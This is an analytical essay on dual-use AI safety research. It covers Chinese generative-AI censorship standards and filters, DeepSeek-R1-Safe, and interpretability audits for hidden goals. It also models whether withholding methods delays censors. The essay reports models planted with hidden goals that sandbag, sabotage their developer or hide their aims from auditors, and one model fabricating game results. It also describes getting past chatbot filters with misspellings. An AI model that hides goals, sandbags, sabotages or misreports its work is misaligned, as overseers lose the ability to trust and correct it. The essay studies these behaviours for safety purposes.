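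China's written rules set much lower minimums. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect that November, calls for at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard confirms that these tests exist, but not the numbers in the press, which may reflect what officials ask for informally or what large companies prepare to be safe. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a much larger collection, a state institute's safety benchmark with 400,000 prompts.

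The test questions a model should refuse cover inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography and discrimination. A Chinese developer therefore uses the same tests for political control and for protections that most countries would recognise. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model that refuses to discuss politics would fail. This favours training models to give approved answers, which are harder for users to notice than refusals.

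The process is less predictable than the percentages suggest. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* (2024) quotes a Financial Times passage in which an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that officials came to its office for the audit. The company failed without learning exactly why, asked its competitors for advice and passed on the second attempt, after months of work.

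The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classification models that cover all 31 of its listed risks. It also suggests fine-tuning a model on labelled safety examples and correcting problems with reinforcement learning. Some of these methods are newer than others, but all are published and none depends on recent research.

### Answers that disappear

The Yi-large answer that Financial Times journalists saw disappear could have triggered either a keyword filter or a trained classifier. Huan Li, a chatbot developer quoted in Lider's *China creates socialist artificial intelligence* (2024), said companies typically add classifiers like those in spam filters. More recent measurements suggest that many of the filters are cruder than such classifiers.

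For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions to five chatbots in March 2025. They asked each question five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser, which let them read text that the website removed or never displayed. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China was, its server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the website showed a content warning instead.

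Out of 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Blocks on the question were very consistent, but blocks on the answer varied because the chatbots word their answers differently each time. Of 349 questions with blocked answers, only 29 were blocked this way in all five attempts.

Ablove and colleagues conclude that the services still rely on traditional filtering. Every question blocked at the start contained a word or combination of words that alone triggered the filter. The researchers got past every filter with misspellings, characters that sound alike, or instructions to use substitute words. They couldn't inspect the servers, so a weak trained classifier might explain some of the results, but keyword matching is the simplest explanation.

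Their study deliberately left out refusals that come from the model's own training. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, gives an example that looks more like the result of training or a script, since a filter that only deletes text could not have produced it. When asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave almost identical answers about China's independent judiciary and never mentioned her name.

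### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, is the clearest case of published safety methods being put to political use. Its developers, Zhejiang University and Huawei, report in *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework") that they built Chinese and English training data from domestic and foreign laws and "core values". Each example has a safe reply and labelled reasoning about why it is safe. The developers trained the model on this data, used RLHF and related methods to improve its behaviour, and tested its safety and general ability.

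RLHF dates from 2017, but the labelled reasoning is newer and resembles OpenAI's deliberative alignment from 2024, although the developers name only RLHF. If they took the idea from OpenAI, they used it in a politically compliant Chinese model within about a year. Zhejiang University, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek also helped draft the 2025 national standard, but DeepSeek does not appear to have worked on this model.

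Huawei said on the messaging app WeChat that the model was "nearly 100% successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, Reuters journalist Eduardo Baptista reported. TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* reports that success fell to just over 40% against jailbreaks. It also reports that the "nearly 100%" figure covered 14 kinds of harm, so the figure does not measure political refusals alone. Huawei put the loss of performance at about 1%, according to Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Model Nearly 100% Successful at Avoiding Controversial Topics*.

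This fits Anthropic's experience that refusal training works well on direct questions but badly on disguised ones. It also suggests that new research would help a censor most by improving defences against jailbreaks. Zhejiang University and Huawei already had a method for refusing direct questions with almost no loss of performance, but they didn't have a good defence against jailbreaks.

### False alarms under a narrow policy and a broad one

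Accuracy also matters more to a censor than to a developer guarding against weapons, because political policies cover many more ordinary conversations. Imagine a million harmless questions and a classifier that wrongly blocks 5% of those related to its policy and none of the others. Five percent is the highest rate of wrong refusals that the Chinese standard allows. The shares of related questions in this example are assumptions:

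| | Chemical weapons | Politics, history and religion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share related to the policy | 1% | 20% |
| Related questions | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongly blocked, at 5% | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share of all questions wrongly blocked | 0.05% | 1% |

The narrow policy blocks 0.05% of all questions, the same rate as Anthropic's newest system. The broad policy blocks 20 times as many, even though the classifier is equally accurate on both. To make only 500 mistakes, the political censor would need an error rate of 0.25% on related questions.

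If researchers halved the classifier's error rate, the weapons safeguard would wrongly block 250 fewer people and the political one 5,000 fewer. Reducing false alarms therefore helps broad censorship much more than narrow safeguards. But censors may not care much about false alarms. In the 2025 study, Baidu's chatbot blocked most of the sensitive questions, including ones with harmless answers, and Baidu kept it running.

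### Whether keyword filters are enough

If keyword filters already give censors what they need, publishing better classifiers would do little harm. The Chinese services are good evidence for this view, since they kept using old methods after better ones were public. A filter also doesn't have to stop everyone, and most people who see a warning probably won't try again with misspelled words.

But keyword filters are bad at distinguishing criticism of a leader from a request for the leader's name, and they can't supply an approved answer. A developer that has to answer at least 95% of permitted questions also can't block every sensitive word. China's social media platforms have run into some of these limits. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted machine learning because manual review could not keep up with more than a billion internet users, but human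 censors still judge ambiguous cases, partly because users keep inventing coded language.

Anthropic's research could also help fix a weakness in the Chinese filters. Ablove and colleagues got past Baidu's answer filter by telling the chatbot to abbreviate sensitive terms. Anthropic's red-teamers similarly had a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. Anthropic built its exchange classifier to catch such substitutions, and Baidu could train one to catch substitutes for political terms.

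Keyword filters can keep many people from reading about a famous date or name, but better classifiers would still help a government that wants a useful chatbot with few obvious gaps.

### Which parts to publish

Developers should publish the policy text. Censors write their own policies and gain nothing from a list of restricted chemicals. Publication also lets the public see what the system blocks and object if the list grows. Sharma and colleagues included their full constitutions in an appendix. An attacker could search a published policy for gaps, but a safeguard that depends on hiding what it covers would be weak anyway.

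Hazard-specific data should stay private because synthetic examples of harmful answers about weapons can contain the instructions that the classifier is supposed to block. Withholding these examples doesn't address censorship, since they would not help anyone censor political speech.

The architecture is the hardest part to judge because it works equally well with any policy. Publishing a robust design that needs little compute helps every developer of a capable model guard against bioweapons, which matters because an attacker might need only one poorly guarded model. It also helps governments monitor every conversation. For designs tested on narrow hazards, the protection seems to outweigh the surveillance risk, particularly since flexible classifiers are already public. The case for publishing is weaker when a design's main advantage is accuracy on broad and disputed subjects, because weapons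 safeguards hardly need that accuracy and it would give political censors a capability they lack.

Sharma and colleagues published the general approach behind their training recipe but left out some details to protect the system. Omitting the exact mixture of attacks makes a safeguard harder to defeat, but it would only slightly slow a censor, who can use the published description to generate political examples. To hinder censors, researchers would have to withhold the steps that make the recipe work well on new policies, which other safety teams also need.

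Developers should publish robustness results, including failures, so that others can tell which safeguards work. They can describe types of attack once they have a defence, and keep successful jailbreak prompts private until then. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, disclosed that experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for one of their intermediate designs, but didn't publish them. By contrast, publishing attacks on a censor's filter benefits users, who can use tricks like those Ablove and colleagues described to read blocked answers until the companies fix their filters.

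## Interpretability audits for hidden goals

An interpretability audit is meant to find goals that a model has learned but its developer never intended. Refusal training and classifiers control what a chatbot tells its users, but they can't show whether the model has such a goal. However, a ruling party might use the same audit to look for disloyalty.

### The steps of an audit

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent try to identify them. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. A successful audit of it went roughly like this:

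1. **Suspect a goal.** The agent knew that the model was hiding something, but not what.
2. **Probe behaviour.** It chatted with the model on many subjects and saw little that was odd.
3. **Examine internal features.** It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which match a recognisable subject. The active features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems.
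4. **Form a hypothesis.** The agent guessed that the model had a hidden opinion about AI policy.
5. **Confirm it.** The agent asked about policy until the model showed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI.

The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 with two tools that didn't examine the model's internals, so the internal features were helpful here but not essential.

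Audits often fail at the fourth step. Another model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

### The game that three of four teams won

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for these experiments in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They wanted a model with the concealed aim of doing whatever the reward models used in RLHF score highly, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those flaws and to conceal the aim. The model also exploited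 flaws described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. Lamerton and Roger note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that asking the model directly about its goal never worked under realistic conditions. Having the model write the user's next message worked better, because a model that doesn't disclose its goal as the assistant may do so in another role.

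The result is encouraging, but the winners had the training data as well as the weights, so it doesn't show what they could have learned from the model's internals alone. Every model in the game also had a hidden goal, so a team could not lose by raising a false alarm.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged (hid their real ability on some tests), and the other three did not but had distracting quirks. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, whereas random guessing would be right about half the time. They had labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers.

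Probes that read the models' activations correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the quirks also triggered them. In a second phase, when the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so removing the sandbagging was easier than identifying which models had been doing it.

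### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and nobody can replay a game once they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents to do the investigating, one of which found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. *AuditBench* tests the same idea on a larger scale, with 14 behaviours that include flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

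The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools:

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Attempts that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many passages for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the audited model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the opening words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
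| Summaries from Petri, an open-source tool that simulates risky situations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools were all black-box. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but they made the agent slightly worse on models that Sheshadri and colleagues had explicitly penalised for confessing. Steering towards honesty backfired because the models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

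Even 58% overstates the agent's accuracy, because the agent could submit ten guesses and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than a goal that emerges gradually in ordinary training. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent would probably make better use of the clues.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason to distrust high scores. It reports audits of 163 models with planted biases. Black-box audits did better on models that discussed their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A benchmark full of such models would therefore overstate how good auditors are.

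Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors using five questioning techniques found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what circumstances triggered it. When they knew which politician the model favoured, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%. Checking the training data worked better. It picked out suspicious examples even when they were a small share of the total, though with more false alarms as the share fell. Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that examine a model's internals.

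### Audits before release

Developers now use automated auditors to help decide whether to release a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly.

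The automated auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged damning behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured that evidence. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

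Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a full assessment from September 2026. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The company acknowledges that the assessment had blind spots because most sessions were in English, few were very long, and flaws in the simulated computers could reveal to the model that it was in a test.

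That last problem seems serious, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an experiment in which models compared Petri audits with matching real conversations and rated the audits as less realistic 95% of the time.

Looking inside the model can partly compensate for this. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in ordinary words. In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in test runs, although it had no way to run the game. The autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". In another session, the model gave a lonely user good advice while its activations suggested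 that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise.

Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these readings. But it applied the tool mainly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and the activations came from an early version of the model. Used this way, the tool can help explain suspicious behaviour, but it would probably miss a goal that had never affected what the model did. The company has kept both kinds of check, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers them in a review of the next release's system card.

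### Searching for disloyalty

A ruling party could reuse the automated auditor almost unchanged to test whether a chatbot is loyal to it, since the scenarios and scoring rules are ordinary text. Anthropic already scores its models for "internalized propaganda", which it defines as promoting politically motivated false claims or censorship norms favoured by governments with poor records on free speech. The party would need to rewrite that definition so that the judge model counted departures from the party line instead.

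Feature finding would transfer too. In the audit of the model that opposed AI regulation, one clue was a feature for criticism of governmental systems. A party's auditor would search for the same kind of feature, and the party could then try to suppress it with representation engineering.

Confirming the result would be much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues could check the agent's guesses because they had planted the behaviours themselves, but a ministry wouldn't know what behaviours, if any, were hidden in its own chatbot. It could test the auditor on models it had trained to be disloyal, but catching them all would only show that the auditor recognises the kinds of disloyalty somebody thought to plant.

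A hidden plan to sabotage a company eventually shows up as a deleted file or a disabled monitor, but it is less clear what would prove that a model holds a political opinion. A model has to represent criticism of the party to recognise and refuse it, so an active feature for dissent might mean that the model is about to criticise the party or about to censor a user. The UK game produced false alarms even though there was a clear right answer about whether each model was sandbagging, so an ideological audit would probably produce more.

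Disloyalty also has no stable definition. Officials may disagree about whether stating an accurate youth unemployment figure counts as an attack on the government, and the accepted answer may change within a month. Audits for sabotage have difficult cases too, but whether a model disabled a safety monitor doesn't depend on the government's current position.

A party that cares only about what users read can test the chatbot by asking it questions. Examining the model's internals would add to this in two situations. It might locate suppressed knowledge that a jailbreak could bring out, so that the developer could remove it. It might also reveal whether an AI agent working for the government had plans of its own, which would protect other people as well as the party.

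### How governments check a model's politics

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The 2025 national standard tests compliance by grading a model's answers, so a developer can pass by placing filters around a model that still contains information about the forbidden history.

The standard's test procedures and press accounts of official audits describe testing models with prepared questions, not examining their activations or features. These sources contain no evidence that Chinese regulators use interpretability to check ideology, but that absence is only weak evidence that they don't. A Hangzhou company that failed its first audit didn't learn exactly why, so outsiders can hardly know everything officials do during an audit.

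In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires large language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The exception for judgments users can see resembles the distinction between covert and open censorship.

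*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December by the White House budget office (OMB), explains how to apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency that needs more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and the seller's own bias tests. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political subjects, such as the same request about a politician from each party.

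OMB does not mention interpretability, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Without the weights, an agency couldn't examine a model's internals itself. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them there.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A seller that had planted a bias would be unlikely to report it. But the guidance lets agencies ask whether a developer changed a model to comply with another government's rules, which could expose foreign censorship if the developer answers honestly.

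The table compares these tests with the propaganda score in Anthropic's audit:

| | China's standard | US purchasing guidance | Anthropic's propaganda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | Answering too many forbidden questions or refusing too many permitted ones | Untruthful or covertly partisan output | Promoting favoured falsehoods or censorship norms |
| Evidence | Answers to prepared questions | Sellers' documents and bias tests | Simulated conversations |
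| Who produces the evidence | The developer, with official checks | Mostly the seller | The developer's own models |
| Reads the model's internals | No such test described | Not mentioned | Not for this score |

Anthropic has the tools to read a model's internals, but it uses them to look for concealed motives, not political opinions. None of the three provides an example of interpretability being used in an ideological test. Withholding an auditing method to prevent such tests therefore guards against a plausible but undocumented use.

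### What outsiders can do with an audit

The same methods can expose a trainer who has tampered with a model. Outsiders have already recovered suppressed facts from censored Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An audit might also reveal that a model bought by a foreign ministry secretly favours the country that built it. Sheshadri and colleagues included pro-Russian bias in their benchmark, so auditors can practise on a similar case.

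Open-ended searches are more valuable to such outsiders than to a censor, because a censor knows which subjects it cares about and can write questions on each. An outsider may not know whom a model secretly serves, and Lamerton and Roger's questioning techniques found nothing without that knowledge. Research on finding a loyalty without knowing its beneficiary would therefore help outsiders with their main difficulty.

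Outsiders often can't use the best auditing tools. The helper models in *AuditBench* worked by controlling how the audited model's text began or by removing the usual chat format. Ordinary chat services don't offer this access, and Anthropic no longer lets most customers write the opening of its newer models' answers. The restriction blocks some jailbreaks but makes independent audits harder. Outsiders are even less able to check training data, because the developer holds it and may itself be under suspicion.

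Publishing an audit also helps anyone who wants a model to pass it. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and agent, which lets other researchers compare tools fairly. But a dishonest developer could use the same agent to practise hiding a model's loyalty. As with lie detectors, auditors can reduce this problem by keeping the exact test scenarios private. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, a forum essay without experiments, also warns that published detection methods could teach later models what to hide, because developers train new models on internet text.

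These downsides don't seem large enough to justify withholding general auditing methods. The methods address the risk that a model has hidden goals, they are still unreliable enough to need many people working on them, and a censor can do most of its checking without them by asking the model a list of questions. The case for withholding a finished detector for sympathy with dissidents is stronger, because it would save a censor the work of labelling examples and training a probe but would do little to help check whether a model plans to sabotage its developer.

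## Estimating what withholding would change

Withholding a method from censors achieves little if they can soon get it some other way. It also leaves safety teams elsewhere without the method in the meantime. To weigh these effects, a researcher needs to estimate how much longer each group would wait for the method if it were withheld, and how much each would gain from having it sooner.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

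*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing AI research does more to enable misuse or to prevent it. Attackers gain from publication if they can absorb and apply the knowledge and would not otherwise discover it themselves or learn it from someone else. Defenders gain under the same conditions, but they also need an effective defence to exist and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

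The two conditions for attackers partly conflict. Anyone skilled enough to apply a difficult paper may be skilled enough to make the discovery alone, while people who couldn't make it may not understand the paper. Publication therefore helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone" between these extremes. A large Chinese AI company may be too capable to need a published steering method, and a local police force may be unable to use one, but a ministry with a few engineers who adapt downloaded models would be in the zone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. For example, the argument that censors would get the method anyway may hold for the company but not for the ministry.

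Debates about publishing AI research often borrow from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor, waits for a patch and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but argue that nobody can assume the same of AI research. Steering methods differ from software flaws in almost every relevant way:

| | A flaw in a web browser | A better way to make a chatbot follow rules |
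|---|---|---|
| Would wrongdoers find it anyway? | Often, since they search the same program | Perhaps, if they do their own training research |
| Can they use it? | Yes, often with ready-made code | Only if they can train or adapt a model |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch | No patch stops a trainer from training its own model |
| Can the fix reach people? | Yes, through an automatic update | Only if users can get another model or a tool that detects censorship |

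### A model of who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models some of these factors mathematically. A laboratory must decide whether to release the weights of an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. If it withholds them, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. They might develop one, steal the weights, train a copy on the system's answers or download a rival's model. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, so its average wait is $1/\lambda$ years.

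Commey measures a group's access by the time it can expect to spend with a substitute, giving later years less weight:

$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda + \rho)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly that weight falls. $A$ rises with $\lambda$, so withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative baseline, $\rho$ is 0.35, and the average wait is 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. Adversaries then get about 2.09 discounted years of access, and defenders about 1.90.

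Release adds less to a group that would soon have found a substitute. If the system is worth $q$ to a group, releasing it now raises the group's expected capability $t$ years later by

$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

With the same waiting times and equal $q$, after one year release adds 0.39$q$ to adversaries and 0.50$q$ to defenders. If defenders are the faster group, release adds more to adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, it adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defender.

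These results don't establish that release is better, because that also depends on how much damage each group can do or prevent, on misuse by people who would never have found a substitute, and on irreversible losses. Commey compared four policies, from hosted access to nearly unrestricted weights, on 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Permanent control by the developer was best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones, so it reflects the chosen ranges more than how often withholding is right.

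The model assumes that the laboratory follows its announced policy, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that each group searches independently with a constant chance of success. Commey lists six necessary inputs that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute.

### What carries over from model weights to methods

Commey's main question, who has to wait, applies equally to methods, and so does the calculation for an adversary with several routes to the same result. If a censor would take two years on average either to rediscover a method or to hire somebody who knows it, the average wait for whichever comes first is one year. Commey also considers an adversary that already has a substitute. Withholding then doesn't reduce what the adversary can do, but defenders may still lose a useful tool.

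Other parts of Commey's model fit less well. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded AI model, but only someone who trains or adapts models can use a training method, so casual misuse matters less. Commey's model also lets defenders' gains offset adversaries' gains, as when a patch stops an attack. But a safety team that trains a better-behaved chatbot doesn't make a censored one more truthful, so counting a method's benefits and harms separately is clearer.

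The assumption that safety teams and censors search independently is least realistic for methods, because when another laboratory publishes the same idea, both can read it on the same day.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Let $b$ be the monthly safety benefit to developers who would otherwise lack a method, and $h$ the monthly harm from the censorship it adds. $T_b$ and $T_h$ are the counterfactual delays, in months, for the developers and the censors. Publishing is then worth

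$$b\,T_b - h\,T_h$$

Both $b$ and $h$ must be in the same unit. If the benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, $b$ is the monthly reduction in that chance multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative:

| Situation | $b$ | $T_b$ | $h$ | $T_h$ | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censors would soon get the method anyway | 2 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 36 − 12 = +24 |
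| Censors would wait two years | 2 | 18 | 3 | 24 | 36 − 72 = −36 |
| Break-even | 2 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 36 − 36 = 0 |
| Both groups would wait equally long | 2 | 18 | 3 | 18 | 36 − 54 = −18 |

In every row, the method does more harm than good in a month when both censors and safety teams have it. Publishing is still right if withholding the method would delay censors by only four months, because it would delay safety teams for much longer.

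If both groups would wait the same time $T$, the formula becomes $(b - h)T$. Because $T$ can't be negative, the sign depends only on whether $b$ is larger than $h$. With $b = 2$ and $h = 3$, publishing is worth −6 if the delay is six months and −18 if it is 18 months, so the longer delay increases the loss but doesn't change the decision. Equal delays are realistic when both groups are waiting for someone else to publish, and the decision then depends only on what the method does.

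Expected publication elsewhere also limits both delays. If another laboratory will publish the method in six months, $T_b$ in the first row falls from 18 to 6, $T_h$ stays at 4, and the value of publishing drops from +24 to 0.

The formula simplifies by treating benefit and harm as constant from month to month. A month of better censorship does more harm during an uprising than in a quiet year. Both delays should also end when a better method makes this one obsolete.

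### How quickly training methods have spread

The best-documented cases involve reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. Researchers immediately began trying to reproduce it and logged their work in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reported surpassing the preview version of o1 through simple distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. However, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the ability of the model supplying the answers limits how good the distilled model can be.

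DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1. But an early form of OpenAI's method existed by November 2023, according to Buck's 2026 post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research. The delay was therefore about 14 months from the method's existence but only four from o1's release. The release showed competitors what was possible, which probably sped up their work.

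DeepSeek published R1's weights and main algorithm but withheld the training data and settings. Two months later, ByteDance and Tsinghua University released *DAPO* (2025), an open system for large-scale reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes many other replications from the same period. One project, Light-R1, used R1's answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 73.0% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. Withholding the data evidently did little to slow people who could generate their own from the released model.

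Steering methods may spread more slowly. In 2024, Anthropic described character training, which shapes a chatbot's personality and apparent values, but left out many details. Maiya and colleagues released the first open implementation in November 2025. That suggests a delay of one to two years, but other companies may have reproduced the method privately, and one member of the team works at Anthropic. Anyone can now download the code and training data. The teacher model in the experiments was Chinese, so developers in China already had it.

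| Method | What outsiders could see | First known reproduction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's reasoning training | The finished product | DeepSeek's R1 | About 4 months from release, 14 from the method's existence |
| R1's reasoning training | Weights and algorithm, but not the data or settings | Open systems such as *DAPO* | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's character training | A general description | Maiya and colleagues' open version | 1 to 2 years |

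These cases are few, and unusually many companies were racing to copy reasoning models. Companies would put less effort into copying a new way to make a chatbot follow rules, though a government that badly wants one can pay for the work.

Other evidence suggests that some methods stay private for a long time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that, for models below the frontier, proprietary techniques contributed about as much to efficiency gains as shared ones. Buck guesses that a company's inside information is worth only about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but thinks the most important things insiders know concern alignment training and preventing misuse, and gives character training as an example. If that is right, steering methods leak less than other methods, which makes withholding them more effective against censors but also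 more harmful to safety teams outside the company.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. This doesn't show that methods spread as quickly, because distillation can copy an ability without revealing how the original developer produced it.

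Independent discovery could shorten the delay too, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found simultaneous discoveries to be about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. This may be because AI researchers post their papers early, so others cite a discovery before they have time to make it themselves. If so, the low rate is weak evidence of what happens when the first group withholds its results.

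### Leaks, staff movement and AI-assisted research

A method is harder to protect than a model's weights because someone can explain it in a conversation. For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts how adversaries might obtain such knowledge. The experts rated several routes, including trickery and former employees, as feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight may keep its value for weeks to years. They also note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar argument about published research.

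Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the architecture behind today's language models, announced he was moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%.

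Staff moves between American companies mainly shorten $T_b$, since they spread methods among developers that do safety research. They shorten $T_h$ only if the knowledge then reaches a company that censors. Fortune also reports that ByteDance and other local companies are gaining a larger share of AI staff in Asia-Pacific, but this doesn't show whether their hires brought withheld methods.

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI assistance makes methods faster to reproduce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer that starts six months behind the leader and closes part of the gap each month as methods spread, but that rate is an assumption. AI agents that can write code and run experiments should make methods quicker to rebuild from a rough description. But AI could also make methods easier to keep secret. Buck expects that if AI greatly accelerates a company's research, the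 company might feel less pressure to release its models, so outsiders would see less and hear less gossip.

For a new steering method, a $T_h$ anywhere from 4 to 24 months therefore seems plausible, and the break-even point in the worked example falls within that range. Publishing is better whenever $b/h$ is greater than $T_h/T_b$. With $T_b$ at 18 months, $T_h/T_b$ runs from 0.22 to 1.33, so a researcher should publish if the monthly benefit is more than a third larger than the monthly harm, and withhold if it is less than about a fifth of the harm. Between those values, the researcher needs a better estimate of the delay to decide.

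### Common errors

Counting only what a censor would gain sets $b$ to zero, so withholding always looks right. It also ignores what other researchers would build on a published method. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found about 2.3 times as many record-setting advances when participants could see the leading solutions as when they couldn't. Faster progress of this kind raises both $b$ and $h$, because censors can use the later improvements too.

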